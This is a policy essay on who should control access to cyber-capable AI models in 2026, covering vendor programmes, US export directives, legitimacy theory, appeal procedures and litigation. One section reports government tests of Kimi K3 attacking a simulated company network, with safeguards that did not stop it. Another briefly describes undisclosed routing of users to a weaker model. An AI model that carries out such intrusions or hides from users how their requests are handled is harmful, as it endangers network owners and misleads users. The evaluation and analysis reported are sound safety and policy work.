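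The opposite case is a foreign security engineer with real clients and honest intentions, whose government can force her to hand over what she learns. A check on purpose would admit her because her purpose is legitimate. A rule based on nationality would stop her, but it would also stop the Canadian analyst at the twelve-person firm, who lives in the United States and protects American clinics.

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 invented applicants are foreign, including seven of the ten attackers. The company's check is as good as before and works equally well on foreigners and Americans.

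| System | Attackers refused, of 10 | Legitimate applicants refused, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Company check | 9 | About 500 |
| Nationality rule | 7 | 3,993 |
| Both together | 9.7 on average | About 4,290 |
| Shutdown for everyone | 10 | 9,990 |

On these figures, adding the nationality rule to the company check stops less than one extra attacker on average and excludes almost 3,800 more legitimate people. This result depends heavily on assuming that the check works equally well on everyone. A foreign intelligence service could set up a convincing company with real certificates and customers, and the check might catch very few such applicants. The nationality rule would then be more useful, unless the service recruited an American to apply.

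Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. Affiliation with such an institution might be a good reason to look more closely at a user, but refusing all affiliated users would mostly block harmless work.

In practice, the systems overlap more than the example suggests. Anthropic uses location and ownership when it excludes Chinese companies, and the export rules on intrusion software take into account whether the recipient will attack systems without permission. Judging an applicant on both kinds of information is more sensible than relying on either alone. It still doesn't stop an attacker who needs no approval because an open-weight model is good enough.

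### What the UK and US found in Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after the model became available as a hosted service. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

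The testers used two main tasks. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

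The other task is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

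UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The test used a simulated network with a deliberate attack route and no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences. One success in ten attempts is more useful to an attacker when the nine failures go unnoticed, as they did here.

The results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The comparison is still useful for judging a vendor access programme, because an approved attacker gets something closer to the unguarded closed model, while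 a refused one can download Kimi K3. In July the difference between the two models was still large, especially for writing exploits.

### How long a restriction can last

Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open one. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

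AISI had not yet included Kimi K3 in this estimate. The estimate probably slightly understates what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. AISI also considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, would come out between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in July. The lag is an average of past gaps, and the gap after an unusually large advance could be longer.

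Fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips may also shorten the time open models take to catch up with restricted ones. Klein told CNBC that Moonshot developed Kimi K3 with unauthorised use of the latest Claude. If he is right, fraudulent accounts on ordinary models helped to produce an open model that no access programme can now control. The lag also depends on computing power, which smuggled chips increase.

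Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop he was not sure that the delay, a small setback for adversaries, justified the effect on defenders who obey the law. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years," he said. AISI sees the same delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Both views depend on who gets access during those months. A six-month delay is valuable if a water utility or a mail server's maintainers can use it to find and repair their flaws first. If the check wrongly refuses them, the restriction does little for them, because they face the same attackers six months later with their flaws unrepaired.

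## What gives a company or a state the right to decide?

Restricting access to an AI model gives the organisations that have it time to repair their software, so whoever chooses those organisations also decides whose software is repaired first. AI companies drew up most of the access lists in 2026, and the US commerce secretary attached one to a letter in June. A hospital that is on none of the lists has to wait, and its patients bear the risk even though they never applied for access.

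*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) treats legitimacy as a right to rule. Whoever decides must be justified in making and enforcing rules, and the people affected must have some reason to comply even when they think a rule is mistaken. A footballer accepts a wrong offside decision because the referee has the right to make it. If Anthropic refuses a water utility access, the utility has to abide by the refusal, but it is less clear that Anthropic had the right to decide.

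A company or state can have the right to decide without being perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to support only perfectly just institutions, and that progress towards justice needs working institutions.

### The company's case

Anthropic built Mythos and pays to run it. Under the ordinary rules of business, neither side has to make a deal it doesn't want, and a refused applicant has lost nothing that belonged to it. This is a good reason to give the applicant, but a weaker one to give the applicant's patients or customers, who took no part in the negotiation and whose records sit on the unrepaired server.

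A company also knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, and it can see misuse in its own logs. But people may accept an organisation in one role and reject it in another, as Black points out in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, her study of regulators outside the state. She cites a critic who accepts ICANN, which manages internet domain names, as a technical coordinator but not as a maker of broader policy, because few people can take part in its decisions. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to judge whether a model can write exploits, but they have no special insight into whether a Kenyan port should get access before a Belgian hospital.

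A company can also admit or cut off a customer within a day. That speed is a reason to let it act first, but not to let it decide indefinitely.

A company's best reason to restrict a model is its responsibility for foreseeable harm. A manufacturer that expects its product to help criminals break into hospitals shares the blame when they do. Anthropic made a milder claim in a remark quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, saying "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." But a duty to restrict Mythos doesn't give Anthropic the right to choose who gets it first, because the company could have met that duty by giving the model to nobody or by letting an outside body pick the recipients.

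Anthropic's defenders can reply that giving nobody access would have left the flaws in place, and that no outside body had a procedure ready in April. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues more broadly that companies can build credible governance among themselves without waiting for a Congress that is unlikely to act. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) offers some philosophical support, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even without democracy or a fair agreement behind them. If this is also true of companies, it is true only while the results are good and no better-authorised body can do the job. A company that lobbied against a law would also have a weak claim to authority based on that law's absence.

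### Every seller may refuse customers

Nobody asks what gives a locksmith the right to turn away a customer he distrusts, because the next shop sells much the same locks. Defenders whom Anthropic hadn't picked for access to Mythos in April could likewise go to OpenAI, which was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted users. However, The Next Web describes that model as less capable than Mythos at finding unknown flaws, so these defenders had a worse alternative in the months when the difference mattered most.

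The locksmith's answer doesn't work when no rival sells a comparable product and the customer can't safely wait for one. It also doesn't work if the rivals' decisions aren't independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona to check identity, so an applicant whose documents Persona can't verify might fail both companies' checks. And if White House officials approve both companies' partner lists, as two unnamed people told CNBC, an applicant the officials have rejected gains little by trying the other company.

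Refusing a firm access is also more serious when its competitors have been accepted. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among the eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing. A smaller competitor without access had to sell against products whose makers could check them with Mythos.

The law limits some sellers' freedom to refuse customers. A railway or an electricity company usually has to serve anyone who meets its terms, and competition law can restrict refusals by a dominant firm. It is far from clear that a court would treat an AI model like a railway, especially when rivals release new models every few months.

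A common admission standard for the whole industry would make decisions less arbitrary, but a firm that failed it would be shut out everywhere at once. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that a badly designed industry body could become a cartel, with newcomers begging established companies for licences. The essay's conditions for avoiding this include independent experts, broad membership, consequences for staying outside, and a regulator, insurer or court to give the body's judgements weight.

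### What the seller stands to gain

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it told users when a safeguard had passed their request to an older model, unless the safeguard had flagged the request as possible distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Those users got the weaker answer without being told. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and began disclosing these switches too two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

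Distillation could copy dangerous abilities to a less careful developer, so there is a security reason to stop it. Stopping it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Users couldn't tell which reason had mattered more, because they didn't know anything had happened.

Choosing whom to admit raises the same difficulty. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits when it was about to consider investment offers valuing it at more than $900 billion. A large company that builds its security work around free credits may become a large paying customer within months. Woodward and Rogoyski think the warnings are also partly commercial, because AI companies need enormous sums for training and keep investors interested by announcing small improvements and describing how dangerous their models might be.

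A company that cared only about money would arguably have sold Mythos to everyone, since restricting a product reduces sales. The largest vendors' software also runs nearly everywhere, so they are sensible partners for purely defensive reasons. Good and bad motives would therefore produce much the same list of partners, which makes the conflict of interest hard to detect. The inclusion of partners who matter for security but will never spend much is better evidence. Anthropic did include the Linux Foundation, and it donated $4 million to open-source security, which counts in its favour.

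### The state's case

Voters can remove a government, and Congress can amend the law that officials use. Officials also have a duty to protect a rural hospital even if no AI company wants it as a customer. Most importantly, a state can bind every company in its territory. Anthropic's caution achieves little if a competitor sells an equally capable model to any buyer a month later. Only a government could reliably stop a company that abused its control over access. Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that a less scrupulous company could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

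The June directive made little use of these advantages. It bound one company, and lawyers doubted that the statute covered access to a hosted model. If they are right, the directive gets no authority from Congress having passed the statute. Elections also give it less authority than they seem to. Buchanan and Keohane observe that officials in any modern state have wide discretion, and that the chain from voter to official can become so long that voters have only nominal influence. Voters in 2024 did not choose the organisations in Annex A, the list attached to the commerce secretary's second letter.

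Officials can also use discretion for the government's own purposes. The Next Web reports that the White House opposed a larger Glasswing partly because it worried that there was too little computing power to add users without degrading the service that federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, already received. If this is accurate, the government was partly acting as a customer protecting its own service.

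A month earlier, a federal court in California had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The court found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for refusing a contract rather than protecting national security, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The ruling was preliminary, and the June directive came from a different department, but the case shows that a government can use security as a pretext.

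Commercial interests could make this worse. RUSI notes that President Trump has spoken favourably of the government taking shares in AI companies, as it did when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. If that happened, the government would be deciding whether a company could sell its model while owning shares in that company's rival.

RUSI also sees a danger in private deals between companies and the government. A company that gives the government early access may gain an advantage in winning contracts, and one that has just been labelled a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse. Each company negotiates alone because there is no shared standard it could cite. In exchange for business, the company gives the government influence over its customer list, and the customers who might be left off take no part in the negotiations.

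### The reply from national security

Governments owe their first duty to their own people, and they sometimes have to act at once on intelligence they can't publish. That can justify a short order with little explanation.

An emergency is a weaker justification for an order with no end date, like the one in June. Emergency powers commonly expire unless somebody renews them, which forces officials to explain why the emergency continues. Buchanan and Keohane concede that openness can do harm, for example when negotiators take extreme positions to impress an audience. They still favour a very strong presumption of openness, which officials can overcome if they have good grounds. They argue that public debate can correct the damage from too much disclosure, but the public has no democratic way to correct secret decisions by officials who aren't accountable to it.

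The duty to one's own people needs a limit too. It can justify putting an American hospital ahead of a Danish one when only one can be first, but not ignoring the Danish hospital altogether. Buchanan and Keohane regard ignoring foreigners in this way as a constant temptation for democracies, because their governments answer only to their own citizens.

### Buchanan and Keohane's tests

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their tests for bodies that states create by agreement, such as the World Trade Organization. Anthropic and the Commerce Department are not such bodies, but their decisions affect people in other countries, and no electorate includes everyone affected. The tests were meant to address that problem. The more of the tests an institution meets, and the better it meets them, the stronger its claim to decide, but it can fail one and still be worth supporting if the alternatives are bad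 enough.

Buchanan and Keohane begin with consent. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. Export controls based on the internationally agreed Wassenaar lists do fairly well by this standard. But no ally agreed to the June letter, and no group of democracies has approved the companies' programmes. A foreign agency that joins a programme accepts its terms, but consent means less when staying out would be too damaging, as it is for a small country deciding whether to join the World Trade Organization.

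An institution must also not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. Company access programmes and export controls probably both pass this test. A company that denies a hospital access to its model has not attacked the hospital, and Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that someone has a duty just because they are able to act and nobody else is. A company would fail the test if it knowingly supplied a security service that used the model against dissidents.

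The test of comparative benefit is more demanding, because a decider's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good without too much disruption. Glasswing was clearly better than locking Mythos away, judging by the serious flaws its partners found, but nobody knows whether a wider programme would have done better still. The June directive does badly on this test, because officials let vetted defenders use Mythos 5 two weeks later and could have done so from the start. The Stimson Center would compare both approaches with a different alternative, putting the effort into repairing systems and installing patches faster. While the administration was restricting access, it was proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

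Integrity is the match between what an institution professes and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane count only a pattern of egregious disparity as failure, not a single lapse. Anthropic's hidden switches were a lapse that it corrected within days. The administration has more to explain, because it disclaimed both mandatory licensing and approving releases, and both disclaimers are hard to reconcile with what its commerce secretary did and wrote in June.

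Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on information because outsiders often can't check directly whether an institution meets the other tests. If it persistently withholds the information they need, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate. They must also be able to challenge the standards themselves, including whose interests count. An AI company that reported every quarter on how accurately it screened applicants, but refused to discuss why it put American banks first, would only partly meet these requirements.

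The companies don't publish their refusals, and the US government hasn't published its threshold, its framework or its reasons for the June directive. A state can be more open than this. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act sets out in published articles when the EU's AI Office may demand information from a developer or evaluate its model, and allows independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

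### The four complaints in Black's account

Black studies why people do or don't accept a regulator, and deliberately avoids saying when they should. Her work helps explain why the same arrangement satisfies one audience and angers another. She groups people's demands into four kinds of claim, which apply to both systems as follows.

| Kind of claim | Vendor access programme | Export control |
|---|---|---|
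| Constitutional: written rules and fair procedure | Published rules, which the company can change at will | Statute and regulations, but a letter can bypass the usual procedure |
| Justice: the right aims and values | Protects widely used software first, on the company's own view of what matters | Protects the nation first, so foreigners count for less |
| Functional: expertise and results | Knows the model best, but reports its own results | Has secret intelligence, but its June order cost defenders a tool |
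| Democratic: a say for those affected | None, apart from commercial pressure | An indirect say for American voters and none for foreigners |

Black argues that a good answer to one kind of claim often can't replace an answer to another. An audit showing that Anthropic screens applicants accurately would help with the functional claim, but it wouldn't persuade a critic who thinks that no private company should choose between hospitals. A company can also harm itself by trying to satisfy everyone. ICANN repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to different critics and, according to one account Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes.

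Some regulators gain acceptance by working with a body that people already trust, but that body may want something in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them, and had to give up its blacklists of countries to get that help. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government for Specialized Access, its top tier, could also have mixed effects, since an American power company may find the government's involvement reassuring while a European one may worry about it.

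### Published criteria and secret letters

Suppose a Portuguese water company wants to use a restricted model to check its control systems. If the vendor publishes its criteria for access, the water company can see what evidence it needs and whether it might qualify. If the vendor refuses, the water company can compare the refusal with the criteria. So can journalists and rival vendors, who may point out that the criteria are foolish even if the vendor applied them correctly.

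If a US official sends the vendor a secret letter excluding foreign utilities, the water company may not know that the rule exists. In that case, the vendor with published criteria does better than the state on Buchanan and Keohane's test of information and on Black's constitutional claim. The state still has a democratic mandate, but not from the people of Portugal. Americans may therefore have reasonable grounds to accept a secret letter from their elected government, while the Portuguese may have almost none. The Portuguese would have more reason to accept a decision from an unelected company that explained itself.

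The company could easily lose this advantage, because it can rewrite its criteria overnight, and Anthropic has already dropped its public list of reasons for exclusion. In the United States, though, public promises can have some legal force. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving the public if it publicly signs up to an industry code and then breaks it. The advantage also comes from publication rather than private ownership, so if the Commerce Department published its criteria and gave reasons for its decisions, it would do better than the company on most of these tests, at least for Americans.

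### The claims of countries left outside

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all other countries, dependent to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. For a dependent state, access is a privilege that a producer can withdraw in days, even from an ally.

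European leaders had a chance to object at the G7 summit in Evian that month, where President Emmanuel Macron of France met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to RUSI, the summit's meetings with AI companies did not cover the directive and settled nothing. Other responses have been about building substitutes:

- The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for European AI tools and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure.
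- In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". This is an industry project and not a statement of government policy.
- Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, had launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February.
- Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

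Not all of this was a response to the directive, since Chile's project came four months before it. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could train their own frontier models, because the cost of doing so grows two to three and a half times each year. They think it more realistic for a country to run existing models on its own infrastructure, share capacity with its neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

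Poorer and smaller countries are at a disadvantage even when nobody means to exclude them. Anthropic thought an attack on a typical new Glasswing partner could affect 100 million people. A company that supplies electricity to all of Estonia serves only about 1.3 million. Selecting partners by the total number of people at risk will favour large countries and global vendors, although losing power would be just as bad for each Estonian as for someone in a larger country.

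Countries outside the programme still benefit from it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, users in Ghana get the same update as users in California. The benefit doesn't extend to software that only Ghana uses, such as a local tax system. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger of dependence as mostly a future one, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. For many poor countries, money for patches and trained staff might do more good this year than access to Mythos.

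Excluded countries could be asking for different things. A claim to immediate access for everyone is hard to defend, because possessing a dangerous tool doesn't by itself create a duty to supply every government that wants it. A country that has already built its defences around a model has a better claim to some notice before losing it. Microsoft has offered European customers a related protection by promising to go to court if a government orders it to cut off their service. The easiest claim to meet is that somebody should consider foreigners' interests and explain the decision to them.

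Regulators may ignore even demands that are easy to meet. Black expects them to ignore people they don't depend on, who can't put pressure on them, and whose demands would limit the regulators' freedom without a clear reward. In 2008 she suggested that this was why the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, would not admit India or China. It admitted both the following year, during the financial crisis.

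Most countries asking for Mythos have less economic weight than India or China, but they can take their business elsewhere. RUSI reports that Huawei is already marketing the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, and Stimson Center expects more countries to turn to Chinese models if Washington can withhold American ones at will. An American company could do without one small customer, but if a whole region negotiated together and had a workable Chinese alternative, both the company and the US government would have a practical reason to listen.

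## What can someone do who is refused or cut off?

Suppose Anthropic turns down the twelve-person security-testing firm, or admits it and cuts it off a month later. Does anyone tell the firm, give it reasons and let it respond? Does someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it, and can a court intervene?

Recourse matters partly because most of the people refused are legitimate applicants. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, the company's check refused about 500 legitimate people and nine attackers. If all of them appealed to a second reviewer who was right nine times out of ten, about 450 legitimate applicants would get in, along with roughly one more attacker. That would nearly double the number of attackers admitted. A company could reduce this risk by making the second review harder to fool, for example by telephoning an applicant's clients.

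### Retries and appeals at OpenAI

In mid-2026, OpenAI's support staff told a security researcher that verification for its cyber programme did "not support retries or appeals", in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The rules that OpenAI had posted by late November let applicants try again if the verification page offers them another attempt, but still provide no appeal. Support staff can't override or explain a result.

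OpenAI may never have followed the rule on retries in practice. The researcher said he kept getting a message to retry and did so four or five times without success, while a colleague got through after a few tries on different devices. Anthropic had verified the researcher at once. If his account is right, OpenAI's answer depended partly on which device an applicant used.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user asked only whether OpenAI had correctly recorded the result of Persona's identity check. He says support staff kept replying that retries and appeals were unavailable, although he had asked for neither. OpenAI has some reason to keep its screening methods secret, but it could have said whether its record matched Persona's without revealing those methods.

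OpenAI explains more when someone loses access because of account settings. One user reported in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had e-mailed him in July to say that his paid plan no longer qualified and to explain how he could restore access. But another user, who had lost his approval through a technical fault at OpenAI, reapplied as instructed and failed, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. Support staff told him the new result was "definitive".

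These users applied as individuals. The firm would apply as an organisation, and OpenAI publishes no appeal for organisations either.

### Appeals at Anthropic

Someone who fails Anthropic's identity check gets several attempts and can then ask for help through a form. Someone whose account Anthropic has banned can file an appeal, which its Safeguards team investigates. Anthropic doesn't promise to decide the appeal by a deadline or to assign it to someone who had no part in the ban.

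An organisation refused entry to the Cyber Verification Program has less guidance on what to do next. In October, Anthropic published general grounds for refusal, but it did not promise individual reasons or offer an appeal. The organisation could send a better test report, but Anthropic has not published any commitment to consider it.

Complaints sometimes work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a business that lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026. The business said it got no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, which had apparently been suspended because of a false positive. A security-testing firm in the same position might miss a client's deadline even if Anthropic corrected the mistake within days.

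### What private law can do

A firm that OpenAI has never admitted to Daybreak has no contractual right to access, and OpenAI warns that buying another product doesn't guarantee admission. A firm that loses access does have a contract, but as of August, OpenAI's terms for organisations let it suspend or end access in its "sole discretion", without a refund. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, but they are reluctant to use it to override a power that the contract expressly grants.

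Anthropic's standard commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it suspend a customer if the law prohibits it from providing the service, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. In June the suspension clause clearly covered the Canadian analyst. Her eleven American colleagues had a better argument against suspension, since the directive did not prohibit Anthropic from serving them. Anthropic could reply that it couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. The same clause also lets it suspend service that has become materially more expensive to provide.

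Consumer law offers more protection against one-sided terms, but the firm is not a consumer. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so a person who hunts for software flaws as a hobby might qualify. British and EU law can make an unfair term unenforceable, which might get the hobbyist a refund but probably wouldn't force the company to give her access.

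Discrimination law limits the grounds on which a company may refuse access. A US civil rights statute, section 1981, bars private businesses from refusing contracts because of race, including ancestry. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it also protects non-citizens from private discrimination. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race. A company following a government order would often have a defence. An applicant who was rejected without being given reasons would have little evidence of what the company had considered.

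Competition law is unlikely to help the firm either. American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a dominant ski operator ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival, but it later described that case as close to the limit of liability. EU law restricts dominant companies more, but a claimant would first have to prove dominance, which is difficult while Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other.

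EU data-protection law comes closest to giving a refused person a proper hearing, but it protects individuals, not companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied the restriction to a credit agency's automated score because lenders relied heavily on it.

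A freelance researcher in Lisbon could make a similar argument if she lost access she needed for work because of Persona's automated check. OpenAI would struggle to defend having nobody who could reconsider the result. She would still have to show that no human had made the decision and that losing access to Daybreak affected her seriously enough. If she won, she would get a fresh review, but OpenAI could refuse her again.

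### When constitutional rights apply to a company

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments. If the Commerce Department punished the firm for criticising the department, the firm could sue under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It couldn't bring that claim against Anthropic for denying it access over the same criticism. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim against YouTube, holding that a private company does not become part of the state by hosting a great deal of public debate. If the First Amendment did bind private companies, they would lose much of their freedom to choose whom to deal with.

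A court may treat a company's refusal or cutoff of access as the state's decision if officials compelled it or acted jointly with the company. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court required coercion or very strong encouragement, and said that mere approval of a private decision was not enough. If White House officials review OpenAI's partner list and raise no objection, the choice probably remains OpenAI's. If they order OpenAI to remove a firm, that firm has a much stronger case.

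The firm could also sue the officials. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. But a claimant must show that the officials caused the harm. A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, social-media users lost because they couldn't show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the restrictions they complained of.

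An organisation missing from a jointly chosen list would face the same problem, because it can't tell who left it out. Even if it could prove that officials did, it would still have to show that they violated a constitutional right. There is no general constitutional right to use Mythos, so the organisation would have to claim something like retaliation for speech.

### When the state intends to deny a licence

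An applicant for an export licence has a much clearer procedure to follow. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS must send a written notice before a denial becomes final. The notice gives the legal basis for the denial and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind it. It also names an official who can discuss the application and lists any changes that might save it. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS says otherwise.

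An applicant who is denied an export licence by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads the agency, who will not have handled the case before. The under secretary can delegate the appeal to another official and may hold an informal hearing. Under the regulations, a decision should come within a reasonable time, but there is no fixed deadline. The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it.

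The June directive skipped the notice stage, because Commerce created a licence requirement by letter instead of denying an application. Anthropic could have applied for a licence and appealed if BIS refused. It could also have tried to appeal against the letter, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, and the appeal would have gone to his subordinate, the head of BIS.

### What a court can still review

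Americans can usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court check whether officials explained their decision, considered the evidence and followed the required steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from that review. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that judges are badly placed to second-guess secret intelligence and foreign policy, but it also covers questions judges do understand, such as whether typing a question into a website is an export.

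Courts can hear constitutional claims even when Congress has barred review, because they don't assume that Congress has excluded those claims unless it says so clearly. In *Ralls* (2014), the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind-farm projects. Congress had barred review of the president's decision, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have asked for the same. The government would have replied that Ralls lost property it already owned, whereas nobody has a guaranteed right to export.

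A court can also stop officials who plainly exceed their powers, but this is difficult to prove because an ordinary mistake about what the law means isn't enough. In *Changji Esquel* (2022), BIS had put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow BIS to list it for human rights abuses. The same Washington appeals court left the company on the list because it had not identified a clear and specific limit that BIS had violated.

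The legal criticism of the June directive looks weaker under that standard. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it, and concludes that the directive's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". In an ordinary case, a judge who agreed might well set the directive aside. Under the 2018 Act, that uncertainty helps the government, because a limit that lawyers can reasonably dispute is probably too unclear for officials to have plainly broken it.

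### Bernstein, Junger and speech

The argument that software licensing can restrict speech comes from encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled encryption as a weapon, told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

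The panel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It held that the export rules, which the Commerce Department ran by then, restrained that speech in advance without enough safeguards for applicants. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. There was no deadline for deciding applications referred to the president or administrative appeals, and an applicant who lost could not get ordinary judicial review.

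Most of those procedural gaps remain in export law, but the ruling is not a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it within months so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but required a licence for the electronic version. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider the licensing rules, which had recently been loosened, and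 did not strike them down.

Of these cases, only *Junger* left a binding ruling. It held that source code is protected but left open how much the government can regulate it, so the cases did not establish, as lawyers sometimes say, that the government can't license code. Users of hosted models receive answers in ordinary language, which looks more like speech than source code does, but it is unsettled whose speech a model's answer is. Customers might avoid that question by relying on their own right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about foreign political mail. The government could answer that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, whatever form the output took.

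### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, the customer that went to court, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the directive aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion is American, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

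Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Each argument had a weakness:

- **Export Control Reform Act:** Legion said the Act did not cover this kind of access. Under the narrow review available, it would probably have had to show that the government's reading was plainly wrong.
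- **Administrative Procedure Act:** the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the ordinary review this statute provides.
- **International Emergency Economic Powers Act:** this sanctions law prevents the president from restricting "informational materials", which Legion argued included Fable and its answers. But Mondaq's account of the directive lists only export-control powers as its legal basis, so the government could have said that the sanctions law did not apply.

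Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss, although it was Anthropic that switched the models off. According to the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement. Legion's Canadian developers helped it show this link, because the directive covered them directly. A customer with only American staff would have had a harder time, since the directive never restricted its access.

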